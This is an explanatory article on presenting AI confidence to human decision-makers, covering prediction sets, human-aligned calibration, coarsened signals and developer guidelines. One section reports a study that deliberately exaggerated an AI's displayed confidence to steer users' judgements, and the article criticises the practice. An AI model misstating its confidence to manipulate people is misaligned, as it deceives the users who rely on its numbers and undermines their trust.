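Experiments suggest that showing people a list of possible answers helps in some settings. In 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that people were more accurate with lists that grew longer when the AI was unsure than with fixed-length lists that had the same guaranteed chance of including the right answer. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Dongping Zhang and colleagues compared such lists with simpler displays, including the AI's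 single best answer. On easy images, the lists worked no better than the simpler displays and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the lists were short.

Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez went further and made people choose an answer from the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, people did better under this restriction than when they could also choose answers outside the list. The restriction prevented them from being right when the list lacked the correct answer, but without it, people evidently chose a wrong answer over a list that contained the right one more often than they found the right answer outside the list.

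### Fitting the percentage to the person

A calibrated percentage can mislead someone who knows things the AI does not. Suppose the AI gives 100 patients a 40 percent chance of pneumonia and another 100 an 87 percent chance, and 40 of the first group and 87 of the second have it. Before seeing the percentages, the doctor is doubtful about some patients and confident that others have pneumonia.

| Doctor's own view | AI gives 40% | AI gives 87% |
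|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 21 of 60 are sick (35%) | 2 of 10 are sick (20%) |
| Confident | 19 of 40 are sick (48%) | 85 of 90 are sick (94%) |

When the doctor doubts that a patient has the disease despite an AI estimate of 87 percent, it is usually because she knows the shadow on the X-ray is an old scar. Among the patients she doubts, a higher AI estimate therefore goes with a lower chance of disease. If treatment is worthwhile above a 30 percent chance of disease, she should treat these patients when the AI's estimate is 40 percent but not when it is 87 percent. A doctor who reasonably expects a higher estimate to mean a higher chance of disease would not do this.

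Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that the best policy can require a doctor to take a higher AI number as a reason not to treat, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence rises with the true risk. This cannot happen under a property they call human alignment. It requires that, for any two groups of patients, if the AI's number and the doctor's confidence are both at least as high in the second group as in the first, disease is at least as common in the second.

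They also prove that the solution Nalisnick and colleagues describe, calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, is enough to produce alignment. In the example, the screen would display 20 percent instead of 87 for the patients she doubts, and 94 percent for those she is confident about. This requires recording her confidence before the screen displays the AI's estimate.

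Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effects of alignment in existing data from 471 Americans. They judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and census records, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. Their judgements were better with the AI than without it in all four tasks, but they were better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because the tasks also differ in many other ways.

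*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a later experiment by the same two researchers, with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card, saw the AI's probability that it was red, and could then change their guess. The AI was calibrated in the three main groups, but its alignment with people's confidence differed between them.

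When people first guessed the less likely colour, those with a well-aligned AI switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those with a poorly aligned AI. Part of this gap may not be due to the AI, because the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. In the group with the poorly aligned AI, the cards tended to mislead people in the same direction as the AI's number.

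A fourth group gives a cleaner test because its members saw cards chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but with a recalibrated AI. The researchers had adjusted it for different levels of human confidence, using data from another 302 people. This improved final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for the gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. The recalibration removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough one might improve guesses further.

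Alignment could also make it easier to learn from experience. With five levels of her own confidence and 100 possible percentages from the AI, a doctor may have to learn the right decision for 500 combinations. If the AI is aligned with her, she needs only five cut-offs, such as "when I am doubtful, treat above 60 percent". Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure how much a learner loses along the way compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B possible AI percentages and T cases, the expected total loss can grow at least as fast as

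√(H × B × T),

whatever the learner does. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps the growth down to

√(H × T × log T),

so the number of AI percentages no longer matters. On data from the card game and the earlier tasks, a learner that assumed alignment could do better than one that didn't, even where alignment was imperfect. That learner was an algorithm, and people may learn differently. The theory also assumes that the doctor finds out who had pneumonia, whether or not she treated them.

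### Exaggerating on purpose

If people give the AI's evidence too little weight, a designer could compensate by making the AI look more confident. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used thousands of past interactions to predict how people would respond to advice, then changed the displayed confidence to improve people's final predictions. In tests with hundreds of people on four tasks, showing the altered confidence worked better than showing the AI's original confidence, even when the original AI was well calibrated. They measured improvement by people's confidence in their final predictions as well as by accuracy.

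Adjusting the displayed number to offset people's errors misstates what the system computed, and it helps only the people who make those errors. Based on the average weights from the chest X-ray experiment, a radiologist who starts at 30 percent would need to see 99.9 percent instead of 87 to end at the correct 74. A colleague who also started at 30 but weighed evidence properly would see the same 99.9 and end at 99.8 percent, almost certain of a disease that one in four such patients doesn't have. Anyone who discovered the practice also couldn't take the system's other numbers at face value.

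In the experiment with city photographs, people gained less from the AI when its confidence was simply exaggerated than when it was calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their changes to people's observed responses, which may be why they got a better result.

### Showing less

Hiding detail can correct some of the same errors without showing a false number. Suppose an AI estimates that a loan applicant has a 60 percent chance of repaying, while a loan officer thinks the chance is 45 percent. She approves anyone above 50 percent. If she weighed the evidence as the average radiologist did, and the base rate was 50 percent, she would end at 48 percent and refuse. If the screen instead showed only that the score was above 50, and that applicants with such scores repay 80 percent of the time on average, she would end at 55 percent and approve. That is the right decision if the AI has already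 taken account of everything she knows.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this idea with 150 professional loan specialists. Some saw no AI output, some saw its full risk score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above 30, 50 or 70 percent, depending on their group. The 50 percent group was 4 percentage points more accurate than the full-score group and 6 points more accurate than the group without AI. It was also about 7 percent faster than the full-score group. Given the choice, more than half of the participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full score.

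The researchers had predicted that 50 percent would work best, because someone who has only the AI's score should switch from refusing to approving at that point. Finding this point requires a calibrated AI and a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, but no data on how people misuse the score. The researchers estimate that using past decisions to choose a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but they did not test this on new decisions.

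The specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked. The 4-point gain closed only 40 percent of the gap to ideal decisions, so simply following the AI would have been about 6 points more accurate. A yes-or-no signal is less attractive when people have evidence of their own, because they can't tell whether that evidence has to outweigh an AI confidence of 51 percent or 99 percent.

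In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where people's judgement did add something to the AI's, accuracy was about the same with a three-level signal as with the full percentage. When people had to make every decision themselves, accuracy was clearly better with either signal than with no AI. The three levels were shown as percentages, so the experiment tested the amount of detail but not the use of words such as "uncertain".

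The same experiment offers a way to choose among arrangements without trying them all. Agarwal and colleagues first measured how often people were right at each percentage the AI displayed. They used these rates to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The method assumes that people respond to a displayed 60 percent the same way whatever other cases they see, which may not always be true.

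### Formulas and training

Software can combine the estimates. In their 2022 paper *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity*, Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and two colleagues developed a formula for this and applied it to images that people and several programs had already classified separately. A person and a program together could be more accurate than two people or two programs, even when one of the pair was better than the other, as long as their errors did not overlap too much. Accuracy improved further when the formula used people's confidence as well as their answers. The formula learns from past cases how much weight to give the person and the program, so it avoids the weighting errors people make.

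A formula also beat the AI alone on the chest X-ray data. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7 percent of people's errors came from combining the evidence badly, since a formula using the same two estimates would have avoided them. But the best division of the work between people and the AI was about as accurate as the formula. The researchers also point out that people may exaggerate their estimates if they know a formula will weigh them. For example, a doctor who wants her patient treated could enter 95 percent when her real estimate is 70.

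Another approach is to train the people who use the estimates. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, practice with feedback probably helped mostly by making people better at the task itself. Dreyfuss and Hoong's review of older research found that training seldom works unless it is very extensive, such as a whole course in statistics, and that what people learn in one field rarely carries over to another. Changing the format, for example by replacing percentages with natural frequencies, takes less effort, but people still have to combine the result with their own estimate.

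The procedures differ in the data they require and in how far researchers have tested them on people.

| Procedure | Data it needs | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for both estimates | Both sides' estimates and the true outcome in many past cases | Applied afterwards to judgements people had already made |
| AI decides or displays its number only in selected cases | People's accuracy at each displayed percentage | Fact-checking online; only calculated for radiologists |
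| Yes-or-no signal | A calibrated AI and the cost of each kind of error | 150 loan specialists |
| Percentage calibrated for each level of the person's confidence | The person's confidence, the AI's number and the outcome in many past cases | Card game |
| Exaggerated percentage | Many records of how people respond to advice | Four tasks with lay people |
| Training with feedback | Practice cases with known answers | Income predictions by lay people |

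Only the loan experiment tested its procedure on professionals doing a version of their own job, and the loan applications were simplified. A hospital that already records its doctors' first estimates would need the same data to use either the formula or the recalibrated percentage. With the recalibrated percentage, the doctor still makes the decision and can ignore the percentage.

### What developers ask of their models

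Developers mostly choose how chatbots express uncertainty to users. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asked models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, with particular care where a mistake could be serious. It also asked them to use conversational language and avoid giving a number unless the user asks or a number is clearly useful.

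In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This applies to both words and numbers, but the constitution has no rule for when to give a percentage. Neither company's document defines the probability meant by a word such as "likely", whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does so for its reports. A user who wants a percentage will therefore usually have to ask for one, and should also ask what it is a percentage of.
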